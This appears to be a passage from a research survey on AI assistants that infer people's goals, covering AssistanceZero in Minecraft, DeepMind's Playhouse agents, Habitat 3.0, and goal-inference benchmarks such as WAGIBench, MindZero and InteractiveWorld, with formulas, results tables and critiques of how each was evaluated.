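| D(p ‖ p old) | keeps the goal head near the prediction it made during the round | 0, rising to 30 |
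| −log p(aᴾ) | makes the human-action head predict the person's action | 1 |

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The third term uses the true plan, which is available to the training program but not to the assistant. It gives the network the right answer for every cell, whereas PPO's main signal is a single number per step. Laidlaw and colleagues added the fourth term because the goal head tended to overfit to the most recent houses. Without it, the assistant's share of the house fell from about 25% to 18%. Without memory, the share was about zero, so this assistant depended on observations from earlier in the round.

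### Results with a simulated builder

The table shows averages over 1,000 test houses. The principal is the network that imitates people. A round ends after 1,500 steps if the house isn't finished.

| Assistant | House completed | Principal's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
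| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search while playing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the share of the house that the principal built fell from 70.8% to 52.8%, so two thirds of the assistant's contribution replaced work the principal would have done anyway. The proportion was about the same in the fruit experiment, where it limited the gain in score, but in Minecraft this replacement is most of the benefit. The principal took 21% fewer actions, and because the pair also completed more of the house, the principal took about 30% fewer actions per percent completed.

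The last row shows that AssistanceZero's lead doesn't come from extra computation during play. But it did use more computation in training. AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million steps and ran 100 simulations at each, while the PPO assistants trained on about 4.9 million steps without search. More training might have improved PPO somewhat, though an assistant that has stopped placing blocks has little to learn from.

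### Which model of a person trains the best assistant

All these results depend on the simulated builder, which must resemble real people for the assistant to help them. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build alone purely by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three used behaviour cloning, the imitation method from the Overcooked studies, on 18 recorded rounds by five people. In half the rounds the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. One of the three models learned from the solo rounds, one from the assisted rounds and one from all 18.

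The remaining three models combine the clones with tree search, a method called piKL. The search looks for actions that earn reward but starts from the clone's probabilities, so in effect the model maximises

expected reward − λ · D(π ‖ π clone)

A large λ keeps the model close to recorded behaviour, and a small one lets it build more efficiently.

The table shows the two reward-maximising models and the versions of the other two kinds that used all the recordings. *Cross-entropy* measures how badly a model predicts people's actions. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Here it is calculated on rounds where people built alone.

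| Builder | Cross-entropy | House built after 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the clone typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the action a person took. The PPO model assigned about one in 200,000, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 actions. A house can be built in many equally good orders, and a model that has learned only one of them assigns very low probability to the actions of anyone who uses another.

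The clone predicts individual actions best but builds too slowly, probably because small errors take it into situations that the recordings don't cover. Adding search brings its speed close to that of people with little loss of accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the search to balance speed and accuracy, so the match with human speed is partly a result of tuning. The clone built 39% of the house in three minutes with a stronger search setting and 21% with a weaker one.

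They then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, with more of the house built and fewer actions needed from the builder. Those trained with PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst. The test somewhat favours the piKL-trained assistants, because six of the eight test partners derive from the same 18 recordings. Only one of the eight assistants, trained with the piKL model in the table, later played with people, so the ranking of the human models hasn't been checked with people.

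Still, the result counts against training an assistant only with a reward-driven principal, as Woodward and colleagues did in the fruit game. In a ten-step round with two kinds of fruit, there are few good ways to play, and people scored almost the same as the artificial principal. In MBAG, the reward-maximising builders had made about three times as much progress as people after three minutes, and they worked in ways that people rarely do. When a task can be done well in more ways, a principal's score is weaker evidence of whether it behaves like a person. The fruit game's principal learned together with an assistant, but the reward-maximising builders learned alone, so MBAG doesn't show how a principal that had learned to signal its plan would compare.

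Eighteen recordings take little effort to collect, so the same remedy would be practical for the fruit game. However, the piKL builder is an incomplete model of a partner because its search assumes that the other player will do nothing. Apart from anything the clone learned from the rounds with a helper, the builder is a literal principal in Milli and Dragan's sense, meaning that it doesn't choose actions to make its plan clear.

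### Sixteen people, four conditions

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their AssistanceZero assistant with one trained by imitation in two stages, much as developers train language models on large amounts of text and then fine-tune them on examples of good answers. The imitation-trained assistant first learned to predict the clone's actions in 10,000 simulated rounds, with the plan removed from its input. It then learned to copy the experienced helper from the recordings. With a simulated builder, it placed only 2.9% of the house and saved the builder 4 of 245 actions, while the AssistanceZero assistant placed 26.0% and saved 66. The imitation-trained assistant had just nine rounds of good help to copy, so its failure shows little about what imitation could do with more data.

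The human study used the within-subjects design described earlier. Each of 16 participants built one house five times, first for practice and then alone and with each of three assistants. The order of these last four conditions was random and followed a Latin square, so each condition came in each position equally often. Each participant had a different house, and Laidlaw and colleagues state on their project page that none of the assistants, including the human one, had seen any of the houses before. The assistant ran 20 simulations per move rather than 100, and 20 is roughly how many an older graphics card can run in real time.

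| Assistant | Helpfulness from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

AssistanceZero's rating is about 60% of the way from the imitation-trained assistant's to the expert's. The expert set a high standard because he knew both the game and the research problem. According to the acknowledgements, he was Micah Carroll, who also led the first of the Overcooked studies discussed earlier.

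People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). A one-sided test checks only for a decrease, and this result corresponds to p < 0.10 in the more common two-sided test. That is weaker statistical evidence than the fruit experiment gave for its gain in score, but it concerns the person's effort, which the fruit experiment didn't measure. The count includes breaking blocks that the assistant misplaced, but not walking, looking around or working out what the assistant is doing.

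Each person had one house, so the study can't separate people who were hard to help from houses that were hard to guess. It also appears to have tested a single trained copy of each assistant, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Participants had already built their house at least once before the scored rounds. Someone building for the first time, or making up the plan along the way, would probably give less consistent clues.

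### Learning from corrections

Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one recorded round, it built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped remove the others.

An invented example shows how much a single broken block can reveal. Suppose the assistant gives the higher wall a probability of 70% and the lower one 30%. A person who wants the higher wall breaks a top block by mistake in 1% of moves, and one who wants the lower wall does so in 30%. After seeing a top block broken, the assistant should give the lower wall

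(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.090 / 0.097

or about 93%. Breaking each of the other top blocks is then worth 0.86 on average. The top row of a seven-by-seven house has 24 blocks, so one action by the person could save them another 23. AssistanceZero doesn't apply this formula. Its network has learned from many houses that the blocks in a top row usually belong together, so the goal head changes its prediction for the whole row and the search finds that removing it pays.

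Placing blocks shows much less clearly that a player wants the lower wall, because every block of that wall also belongs in the higher one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every good move for one goal is also good for another, no single such move can make a literal assistant certain of the first goal. Breaking a top block makes sense only if the goal is the lower wall, so players in MBAG can make a clear correction that isn't possible in that paper's four-block example.

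Mistakes are also easier to undo here than in the fruit game. A misplaced block loses a point, and removing it earns the point back. If an assistant is right with probability *p*, each block it places earns 2p − 1 on average if nobody ever removes its mistakes, but nearly *p* if somebody soon does. The assistant can therefore build at much lower confidence than the 79% that the fruit game required. In their own grid game, however, Zhang and colleagues warn of large penalties when an assistant helps towards the wrong goal and later switches to another.

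The pair earns a point whether the person or the assistant removes a misplaced block, so apart from the time lost, the reward gives the assistant no reason to spare people this work. The drop in people's actions suggests that corrections didn't cancel out the help in this study, but a designer who cares about effort could subtract from the pair's reward for each action the person takes, as Woodward and colleagues did in some of their games.

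### Work that followed

The only direct successor to AssistanceZero seems to be BlockAssist, from Gensyn, a company that develops a network for decentralised machine learning. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, it keeps the hidden goal, the prediction of human actions and the tree search, and adds further training on a recording of the player after each session. An AssistanceZero assistant's weights stay fixed during play, so it can't carry a person's habits over to the next house, whereas BlockAssist might. But improvement between sessions could also come from the assistant memorising a house or the player becoming quicker. The announcement reports no evaluation that distinguishes these explanations, and Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)* states that the company no longer maintains the project.

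Laidlaw and colleagues proposed extending assistance games to language models, with chat messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as the hidden goal. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) set up such a game in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, but argue that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in natural language. A goal head needs a fixed format, such as the grid of cells, which goals in natural language don't have. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose a handful of possible intentions and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's replies and asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the downside of asking.

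Corrections also affect whether an assistant should ask a question. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1, and answering a question or correcting a mistake reduces that value by 0.2. If the assistant's first response is final, asking has an expected value of 0.8 and guessing 0.5. If the user can correct a wrong guess, the expected value of guessing rises to 0.9, because half the time no correction is necessary. In the study's question-answering task, asking likewise often had no advantage once users could correct REVOIR. On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In these tests, language models simulated the users and the assistant received only text.

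The approach is also limited to players who want the same thing. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this rules out a coach, who may let a learner fail now so that they do better alone later. MBAG's reward for a finished house is the same whether or not the person could build the next one without help.

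No published version of MBAG appears to give the assistant images. The closest work is *GuessBench* (2025), in which a model sees a hint and a picture of something a Minecraft player has built, and has to guess what it represents. In one version, the model can guess again after a wrong answer. This tests whether a model can recognise a structure made of blocks, but the model doesn't help anyone build. A correct answer such as "house" would be of little use to an MBAG assistant, which has to predict the block in each cell.

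## Agents that see three-dimensional worlds and work with people

The assistant in MBAG had to infer a whole house, but it received the contents of every cell from a program. Other researchers have put agents in three-dimensional worlds where the agents see through a camera and act alongside people. None of these agents has to work out the main goal from its partner's behaviour. In one series of trials, a person types what they want. In another, the simulator gives a robot the coordinates of the objects to move. In a third, all the players know the aim of the game. The trials therefore mostly test perception and coordination.

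### Setters and solvers in the Playhouse

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by a group at DeepMind, introduced the Playroom, an L-shaped room with randomly placed toys and furniture. Two players, a *setter* and a *solver*, each control a virtual robot that can walk around, pick things up and type messages. The setter receives a general prompt, such as to ask the other player to lift something. The setter then looks around the room and turns the prompt into a specific instruction or question, acting as a principal who states the goal in words. The solver carries out the instruction or answers the question.

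The solver must still infer some of what the setter wants, because people's instructions can be ambiguous. In one recorded round, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard beside the same table and lifted it. The researchers counted the round as a success, although the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane.

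The group recorded 610,608 rounds between people, about two years of play, and used most of them to train an agent. The agent saw images of 96 × 72 pixels, read the typed messages and acted 15 times per second. It couldn't start by learning from reward, because nobody can write a scoring rule for everything a setter might ask, and human ratings are almost useless while the agent still moves at random. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater has to watch about 1,000 attempts to find one success to reward.

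The researchers therefore began with behaviour cloning, the imitation method used in the Overcooked and Minecraft studies. The network minimises

L = −Σ log π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the action the human solver took at step *t* and o₀ to oₜ are the images and messages up to then. As probably happened with the clone in MBAG, a small mistake can take the agent into situations that the recordings don't cover, and further mistakes follow. In the worst case, the total damage grows with the square of the length of the round.

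To make better use of the recordings, the researchers added a *self-supervised* exercise, meaning one whose correct answers come with the data, so nobody has to label anything. The network receives an image from one recording together with an instruction, which comes either from the same recording or from a different one. It then estimates the probability D that the two belong together, and training minimises

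L = −log D(image, own instruction) − log(1 − D(image, other instruction))

This works because a solver told to lift a red robot usually ends up looking at one. To do well, the network has to learn what the words refer to in the image. In another exercise, the network had to recognise which coloured objects were in view. The simulator supplied the correct answers during training, so this exercise was not self-supervised.

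The last addition let the agent learn from its own play. A second network, the *discriminator*, learned to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent, and the agent earned more reward when the discriminator classified its play as human. An agent trained this way can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Its partner was a replay of a recorded human setter in half of these training rounds and another agent in the setter's role in the rest.

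The table shows how often raters judged the solver successful when the researchers tested it with replayed human setters. Each row adds one element to the training in the row above.

| Solver | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 20.1% |
| With the two extra exercises | 37.3% |
| With reward for human-looking play | 46.8% |
| With replayed human setters in training | 57.0% |
| People | over 90% |

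The agents could also combine words they had learned separately. The researchers removed every round containing an orange duck, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. An agent trained on the remaining rounds could lift an orange duck, or name its colour, almost as well as one trained on every round.

A year later, the project moved to the Playhouse, which has several rooms and five-minute rounds. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues simplified the training. Their agent, MIA, learned only by imitation and by matching images with text, without a discriminator or any information from inside the simulator. It also received a new image only once every eight actions, which improved its performance, though the team couldn't determine why.

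In live tests, MIA succeeded in just over 70% of interactions, about 75% of the rate for human solvers. (The abstract gives 75% as MIA's success rate, apparently by mistake.) The testers gave ordinary instructions and did not search for weak points. MIA could not follow an instruction whose verb was not in its training data, but about an hour of human demonstrations was enough to teach it to clear a table or shelf.

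### Learning from people's judgements of progress

Human ratings became useful once an agent usually did something sensible. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues asked raters to watch recordings from the solver's viewpoint and mark when it moved towards or away from the instructed goal. The raters made about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 recordings, an average of about 14 per recording.

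It is hard to say which of two recordings is better when they show different rooms and different tasks, so Abramson and colleagues compared two moments in the same round. They trained a reward model, a network that gives each moment *t* a utility U(t), based on all the images and messages up to then. The predicted probability that the solver made progress between t₁ and t₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(U(t₁) − U(t₂)))

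Training raises this probability when all the marks between the two moments are positive and lowers it when they are all negative. The agent's reward for each step is then

r = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose the setter asks for a duck on a shelf, and the utility is 0 at the start, 1 when the solver is holding the duck and 2 when the duck is on the shelf. The solver earns 1 for picking the duck up and another 1 for putting it on the shelf. If it drops the duck and the utility returns to 0, it loses the first point, so repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck earns nothing before discounting. This reward has the same form as MBAG's, but it is based on people's judgement rather than a count of blocks.

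To stop the reward model from ignoring the instruction, the team sometimes swapped in an instruction from another round and treated the solver's behaviour as wrong. They then took an agent trained by imitation and trained it further with both imitation and the new reward. During this stage, the program rebuilt a recorded room and replayed the human setter's moves while the agent acted freely. The agent received realistic requests, but the replayed setter could not react to it or answer questions.

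In live play, setters judged 89% of the new agent's interactions successful, significantly more than for an agent trained by imitation alone. The new agent also finished its tasks sooner. The paper gives its success rate as 92% of the human solvers' rate in some places and 93% in others. Both figures imply that people succeeded about 96% of the time, so the agent failed roughly three times as often as a person.

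The team compared this approach with hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as putting one named object next to another. Agents trained on those rewards did well on the six tasks but badly on requests that people had made up, because the rewards didn't capture what people meant by their requests.

Abramson and colleagues warn that training with the new reward may produce short-sighted agents, because raters had to mark irrelevant actions as steps backwards and a necessary detour can look irrelevant. If the solver must empty a box to reach the toy at the bottom, for example, raters who penalise the emptying will teach it to leave the box alone. The gains were also larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions.

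### Live play and recordings can give different answers

The Playhouse studies used several kinds of test, which differed in what the setter did while the agent acted and in who judged the result.

| Test | The setter | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, replayed | repeated recorded moves | a rater watching a recording |
| 2020, live | reacted to the agent | a rater watching a recording |
| 2021 and 2022, live | reacted to the agent | the setter |
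| Standardised Test Suite, 2022 | stood still | a rater watching a recording |

In 2020, the best agent succeeded in 57.0% of replayed rounds and 59.0% of live ones. The researchers suggest that the live rate was higher because setters could get out of the agent's way. But unlike the live test, the replayed test left out requests to hand something over, because a recorded setter can't respond when the solver approaches.

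*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) explains why scores from live play can be misleading, even though live play is the aim. Setters tend to give weaker agents easier instructions, which raises those agents' scores. Suppose agent A succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds at 80% and 30%. If setters give A equal numbers of each but make 80% of B's requests easy, both agents score 70%. With the same even mix as A, B would score 55%.

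The team's alternative, the Standardised Test Suite, tests every agent in the same 160 situations, taken from recordings of people. The program replays a recording up to a chosen point, such as the moment after the instruction, and then hands control to the agent. Each agent gets ten attempts at each situation, and raters watch videos of the attempts and mark the first success or failure in each. Raters can skip through the videos, so the test took less than a sixth of the human time needed for live evaluation. The live tests took about 2,200 five-minute rounds per agent, or more than 180 hours.

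The suite ranked agents much as live play did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation with live play was 0.64 for scripted tasks and 0.46 for how well an agent predicted recorded human actions. The published significance levels for the last two figures imply that about 19 agents were compared. With so few agents, the true correlation for the suite could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.9, so its advantage over the scripted tasks is less certain than it looks. There is clearer evidence that a network can get better at predicting people's actions without becoming a better partner, because so many of those actions are unimportant. In the 2020 study, the agents that raters judged best predicted human actions less accurately than the agents trained without the discriminator.

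Scores from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly. The average person scored about 73% on the suite, far below what human solvers scored in live play. The researchers attribute this to clumsy use of the controls, misread instructions and strict raters. A rater also knows only what the setter typed. In the round with the keyboard and the aeroplane, only the setter could have judged whether the solver had lifted the right object.

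The motionless setter also rules out tests of dialogue or passing objects. The problem would be worse in a hidden-goal game, because a frozen principal provides no more evidence about the goal once the assistant takes over. Replaying the principal's recorded moves wouldn't fix this, since the principal might walk towards a lemon that the assistant has already collected.

### Tidying a simulated home together

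In the Playhouse, the setter gave instructions and watched the solver work. Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat 3.0*, tested robots that share the work with a person. Their simulator puts a human figure in a furnished home with a four-legged robot that has an arm. Either a program or a person using a mouse and keyboard can control the figure.

In one task, the robot must find the figure and follow it at a distance of one to two metres. The researchers tested this only with simulated people. The robot had a depth camera, which records how far away things are, and a sensor that always gave the figure's distance and direction. It found the figure in 97% of rounds. Without the location sensor, it had trouble finding the figure, and without a camera, it tended to collide with the figure more often. Even with all its sensors, about half of the rounds ended in a collision, roughly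 the same as for a hand-written program that had a map of the home.

In the second task, a person and the robot had to move two objects to their assigned places. The robot received the coordinates of both objects and both destinations, which specified the shared goal from the start. It also had depth cameras and the location sensor, but it received no information about which object the person intended to move.

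Each of 30 participants did ten rounds alone and ten with each of two robots, in a balanced order. One robot had trained with a single simulated partner that learned alongside it. The other had trained with three scripted partners: one that always moved the first object, one that always moved the second, and one that moved both.

A round took 1,253 steps on average when people worked alone, 937 with the first robot and 1,015 with the second. These savings of 25% and 19% were both statistically significant, but the difference between the robots wasn't (p = 0.053). If anything, the second robot saved less time despite doing more of the work, which is another reason not to measure help by the share of the work the assistant does.

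Puig and colleagues had also tested the robots with ten simulated partners, most of them new to each robot. Comparing those results with the results from people shows how well the simulated tests predicted the robots' performance with people.

| Measure | Test partners | Robot trained with one partner | Robot trained with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rounds | simulated | 51% | 72% |
| | people | 100% | 100% |
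| Speed compared with working alone | simulated | 106% | 102% |
| | people | 134% | 123% |
| Objects moved by the robot | simulated | 45% | 53% |
| | people | 36% | 44% |
| Rounds with a collision | simulated | 25% | 17% |
| | people | 12% | 13% |

Tests in simulation and tests with people gave the same result for which robot saved more time and which moved more objects. Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests can indicate how robots will rank with people. The support for this is weak for speed, because the gap in simulation was four percentage points, with a spread of 34 points for one robot and 15 for the other, and the gap with people might be due to chance. Two methods that rank two robots at random would also agree half the time. The simulation results also suggested that the first robot would often fail to finish, but neither robot ever failed to finish with people.

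That last difference arose because the robot trained with one partner had learned to go for one particular object and leave the other. A simulated partner that went for the same object could stall the round, but people saw which object the robot was after and took the other one. In this study, then, the person rather than the robot inferred a partner's intention from its movements. This makes the robot look more cooperative than it is, and it takes some mental effort from the person, which the study did not measure.

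The trial also required little of the robot's vision. In the main simulated tests, the robots chose among ready-made skills, such as walking to an object or picking it up. These skills used a map of the home and worked without error, and the tests with people apparently used them too. When the researchers replaced them with skills the robot had learned from its own sensors, the completion rate with familiar simulated partners fell from 78% to just over 40%. Using colour images instead of depth images made almost no difference.

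### Teammates in Capture the Flag and companions in commercial games

In Capture the Flag, two teams each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes agents that learned a version of this game in the first-person shooter Quake III Arena, using only pixels and game points as input. Teammates have the same aim, so an agent never has to ask or infer what its partner ultimately wants. It only has to anticipate what the partner will do next, for example to decide whether to follow them or defend the base.

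Victory comes only at the end of a match, so it is a poor guide to individual actions. Each agent therefore learned its own internal rewards for events during the match as well. The agents trained together as a population, so each one had a range of partners and opponents.

In a large tournament, the agents had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as opponents and as teammates. This shows that agents trained on pixels can be useful on a human team. But a win rate, like any joint score, does not show what each player contributed. The agent may be defending while the person attacks, or it may be capturing every flag on its own. Telling these cases apart would require a record of each player's actions and, ideally, a comparison with an equally skilled agent that ignores its teammate.

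Competition between teams may also have made it easier to play with strangers. Capture the Flag is both competitive and cooperative, so Carroll and colleagues' contrast between the two kinds of game applies here. A strong agent can beat the other team even if it coordinates poorly with its own.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, resembles the Playhouse solver but works in commercial video games. It is built on Gemini, a multimodal language model, and takes the screen image as input and plays with keyboard and mouse actions. Users tell it what to do, and it can discuss its plans with them. Google DeepMind released it as a research preview to a small group of academics and game developers.

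The company demonstrates SIMA 2 as a companion, but it measures how often the agent completes the tasks it is given. A high completion rate shows that an agent can understand a request and act on it in a complex scene. To show that the agent helps a player, an experiment would also have to measure what the player achieves alone, as the Habitat study did.

### When nobody states the goal

A baseline from the 2020 Playroom study gives some idea of how much these agents rely on instructions. One imitation agent, trained without language input, could see the room and the setter's robot but did what the setter wanted in fewer than 5% of rounds. Such a network might still be able to learn goals from movement, since this one had only the simplest form of training and a setter who has typed an instruction has little reason to move in a way that reveals the goal. In the fruit game, by contrast, the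 principal works towards the goal throughout the round.

An agent trained without vision also did badly in that study. But in the later test suite, a similar agent answered questions reasonably well, because many questions had only a few possible answers, such as yes or no. It failed at almost every instruction that involved moving or handling objects, so success at those tasks is better evidence that an agent understands what it sees.

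The Playhouse studies also leave open whether the solver saved the setter any effort. When both players were human, an average of about 39 seconds passed between one instruction and the next, and a setter who wanted a toy on a shelf might have been quicker putting it there without help. The studies had no unassisted baseline because the setter's job was to give instructions.

The Habitat task has such a baseline and could test goal inference with only a small change. The person would know where a dozen objects belong, and the robot would no longer receive its list of coordinates. After seeing the person carry two cups to the kitchen, the robot would have to decide whether to bring a third cup, a plate or nothing. The experimenter could count steps and misplaced objects, and compare both counts with those for the same robot when it has the list. The difference would show how much worse the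 robot does when it has to infer the goal. The existing trials with people can't measure this because the goal was never hidden.

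## Goal inference from video by pretrained models

A robot with knowledge of cups and how people usually use them could see someone carry two to the kitchen and reasonably guess, without any training in that home, that the third should go there too. Multimodal language models acquire much of this knowledge from training on large amounts of images and text. A designer can give such a model a video of a person, prompt it for the person's goal, and use the answer to direct an assistant.

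LILA's assistants had to learn from reward what a lemon looks like, and they could only infer goals of the kind they had seen in training. A pretrained model already recognises lemons, and it can propose goals that nobody listed for it.

Developers mostly train these models to continue text and to give answers that people like. That training doesn't teach a model to hold back a guess about its partner's goal until it has seen enough, or to judge how much harm a wrong guess does. SIMA 2 avoids the problem because its users tell it what to do.

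### Guessing what the wearer of smart glasses wants

Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, tested goal inference on its own. For their benchmark, WAGIBench, 348 people wearing camera glasses followed 165 scripts to make 3,477 short recordings, 29 hours in total. Each script specifies the correct answer, called the reference goal. In one script, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin and then has a different kind of item in front of them, and the reference goal is to search for whether the second item can be recycled. Every goal is something a phone could do, and about two thirds are searches.

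The models could receive four kinds of input:

- video, usually as 32 still images
- sound, as a written transcript, because none of the models could process audio
- the contents of seven phone apps, such as a calendar and messages, which a language model had invented
- written descriptions of up to five earlier recordings by the same person, with the goal of each

Adding the transcript helped more on recordings where sound mattered than adding phone data or history did on recordings where those mattered. One reason is that speech can come close to stating the goal. In one recording, a speaker isn't sure how to file their taxes, and the reference goal is to search for how to do it. The phone data and history contained a lot of irrelevant material, and scores rose when the researchers supplied only the relevant part.

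In the multiple-choice test, the model picks the reference goal from four options. When the wrong options resembled the right one, people chose correctly 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When the options were less similar, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. This comparison used only recordings where video and sound were enough to identify the goal, because people found the phone data and history too hard to read. It included only models from the Qwen family.

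A real assistant has to come up with the goal without a list of options. In that version of the test, a language model grades each answer 1 for "very relevant", 0.5 for "borderline relevant" or 0 for "irrelevant". GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, scored highest with an average of 0.55. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time. That would be right if 55% of the answers were very relevant and the rest irrelevant, but the average would be the same if 10% were very relevant and the rest borderline.

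The judge sees the reference goal but is instructed not to treat it as the only possible answer, so it can give full marks to a goal the wearer didn't have. In one bedtime recording, the reference goal was to play white noise. A model proposed a 15-minute relaxation exercise, and the judge scored it 1. The multiple-choice test, in contrast, can mark a plausible goal wrong. In a recording of someone drawing a vase, every rater chose a search for drawing tutorials, which counted as wrong because the script called for pictures of vases and flowers.

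The judge's choice between two answers to the same recording matched people's choices 76.8% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (75.2%), so it is a reasonable way to rank models. But those people were judging what would be useful to someone else in a video. Only the wearer knows what they want, and the wearers in these recordings were following a script.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether models can decide when to act. Raters marked the relevant part of each recording, which cut the footage from 155 hours to 29, and the models saw only that part. A model running all day on a pair of glasses would have to find those parts itself.

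The score also doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. Veerabadran and colleagues consider the models far from practical usefulness, but how accurate a model must be to be useful depends on what the assistant does with its guess. Suppose a correct suggestion saves ten seconds of typing and a wrong one takes two seconds to dismiss. Suggestions then save time overall if more than 17% (2/12) of them are correct. If the assistant instead orders a product, and returning the wrong one takes ten minutes, it needs to be right about 98% of the time.

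### MindZero: learning to infer goals without labels

WAGIBench needed scripts because a recording of ordinary behaviour doesn't come with the person's goal attached. MindZero, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested in the construction game described earlier, trains a model without such labels. The model writes down several possible goals, gives the *i*-th goal a probability qᵢ, and receives the reward

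R = Σ qᵢ · [ log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

The first term in brackets is high if the person's actions make sense for that goal. The second is high if the goal was plausible to begin with. The last sum is the bonus for keeping more than one goal under consideration.

Suppose a person's moves so far have a probability of 0.09 if they want the red object next to the blue one, and 0.01 if they want it next to the green one. Both goals were equally plausible beforehand, so we can leave out the second term. By Bayes' rule, the model should give blue a probability of 0.9. That answer scores −2.30, compared with −2.41 for complete certainty in blue and −2.81 for even odds. Without the bonus, complete certainty in blue would score highest.

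The training program therefore needs only the person's moves and a way to calculate how well they fit each goal. The planner described earlier calculates the fit in the construction game, and a large language model does so in a second test, set in simulated homes. In the simulated homes, the second term keeps a model from scoring well by predicting that the person wants every object, since picking up any object would fit that goal.

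At every step, the trained model rereads the person's behaviour and writes a new list of possible goals with their probabilities. The list has two goals in the construction game and ten in the homes. A separate planner uses the list to choose actions. In the construction game, the planner works much like the Q-MDP shortcut, so it never waits just to learn more about the person's goal.

The table gives the speedup over a person whose helper does nothing or is absent. The small model is a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

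| Test | Input for inferring the goal | Person | Small model, untrained | Same model with MindZero | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction game | image | simulated | 1.4% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Homes | text | simulated | 2.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |
| Homes | text | 12 people | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The simulated person in the construction game pauses after every move while carrying an object, which leaves a helper more time to save.

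In the simulated homes, allowing the model only one goal at a time cut the speedup from 19.1% to 10.3%, and removing the bonus cut it to 5.2%. Removing the plausibility term reduced it only to 17.0%.

The trial with people is encouraging, but it covered only four tasks. The published results for each task imply a 95% interval of about zero to 40% for MindZero's speedup. Its lead of 17 percentage points over the untrained model is better supported, with an interval of 3 to 31. We can't tell from the trial whether MindZero or Gemini 3 Flash is better.

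### Assistants that watch and talk

MindZero's helper carries objects itself, but an assistant in smart glasses can only give advice. Two benchmarks from late 2026 test such assistants with simulated users, whose actions may depend on what the assistant tells them.

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-dimensional simulator in which an assistant sees images from a simulated person's viewpoint. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote about coaching.) The assistant can speak, stay silent or declare the task finished, but it can't touch anything. The person tells it the task at the start, so the main goal isn't hidden. The assistant still has to work out what is going on and what the person should do next, such as which chemical bottle to put in which cabinet.

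Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, completing 50 of 120 tasks (41.7%). It succeeded in 85% of the tasks that mostly required a single good decision, such as choosing the cheaper of two offers, but in 20% of those where it had to guide someone through a long job step by step.

Recognition was less reliable than one might expect from pretrained models. In 70% to 86% of failed tasks, depending on the model, the assistant's first error was misreading the scene or forgetting something it had seen. One group of tasks also tests whether the assistant speaks at the right time. For example, it might have to remember that the fridge is open and warn the person before they leave home. Claude Fable 5.1 completed half of these tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 15%.

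The simulated person completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without help. Wang and colleagues instructed it to follow the assistant's guidance rather than its own intentions, so its failures without help don't show that a real person would fail alone. They leave making the simulated people behave more like real users to future work.

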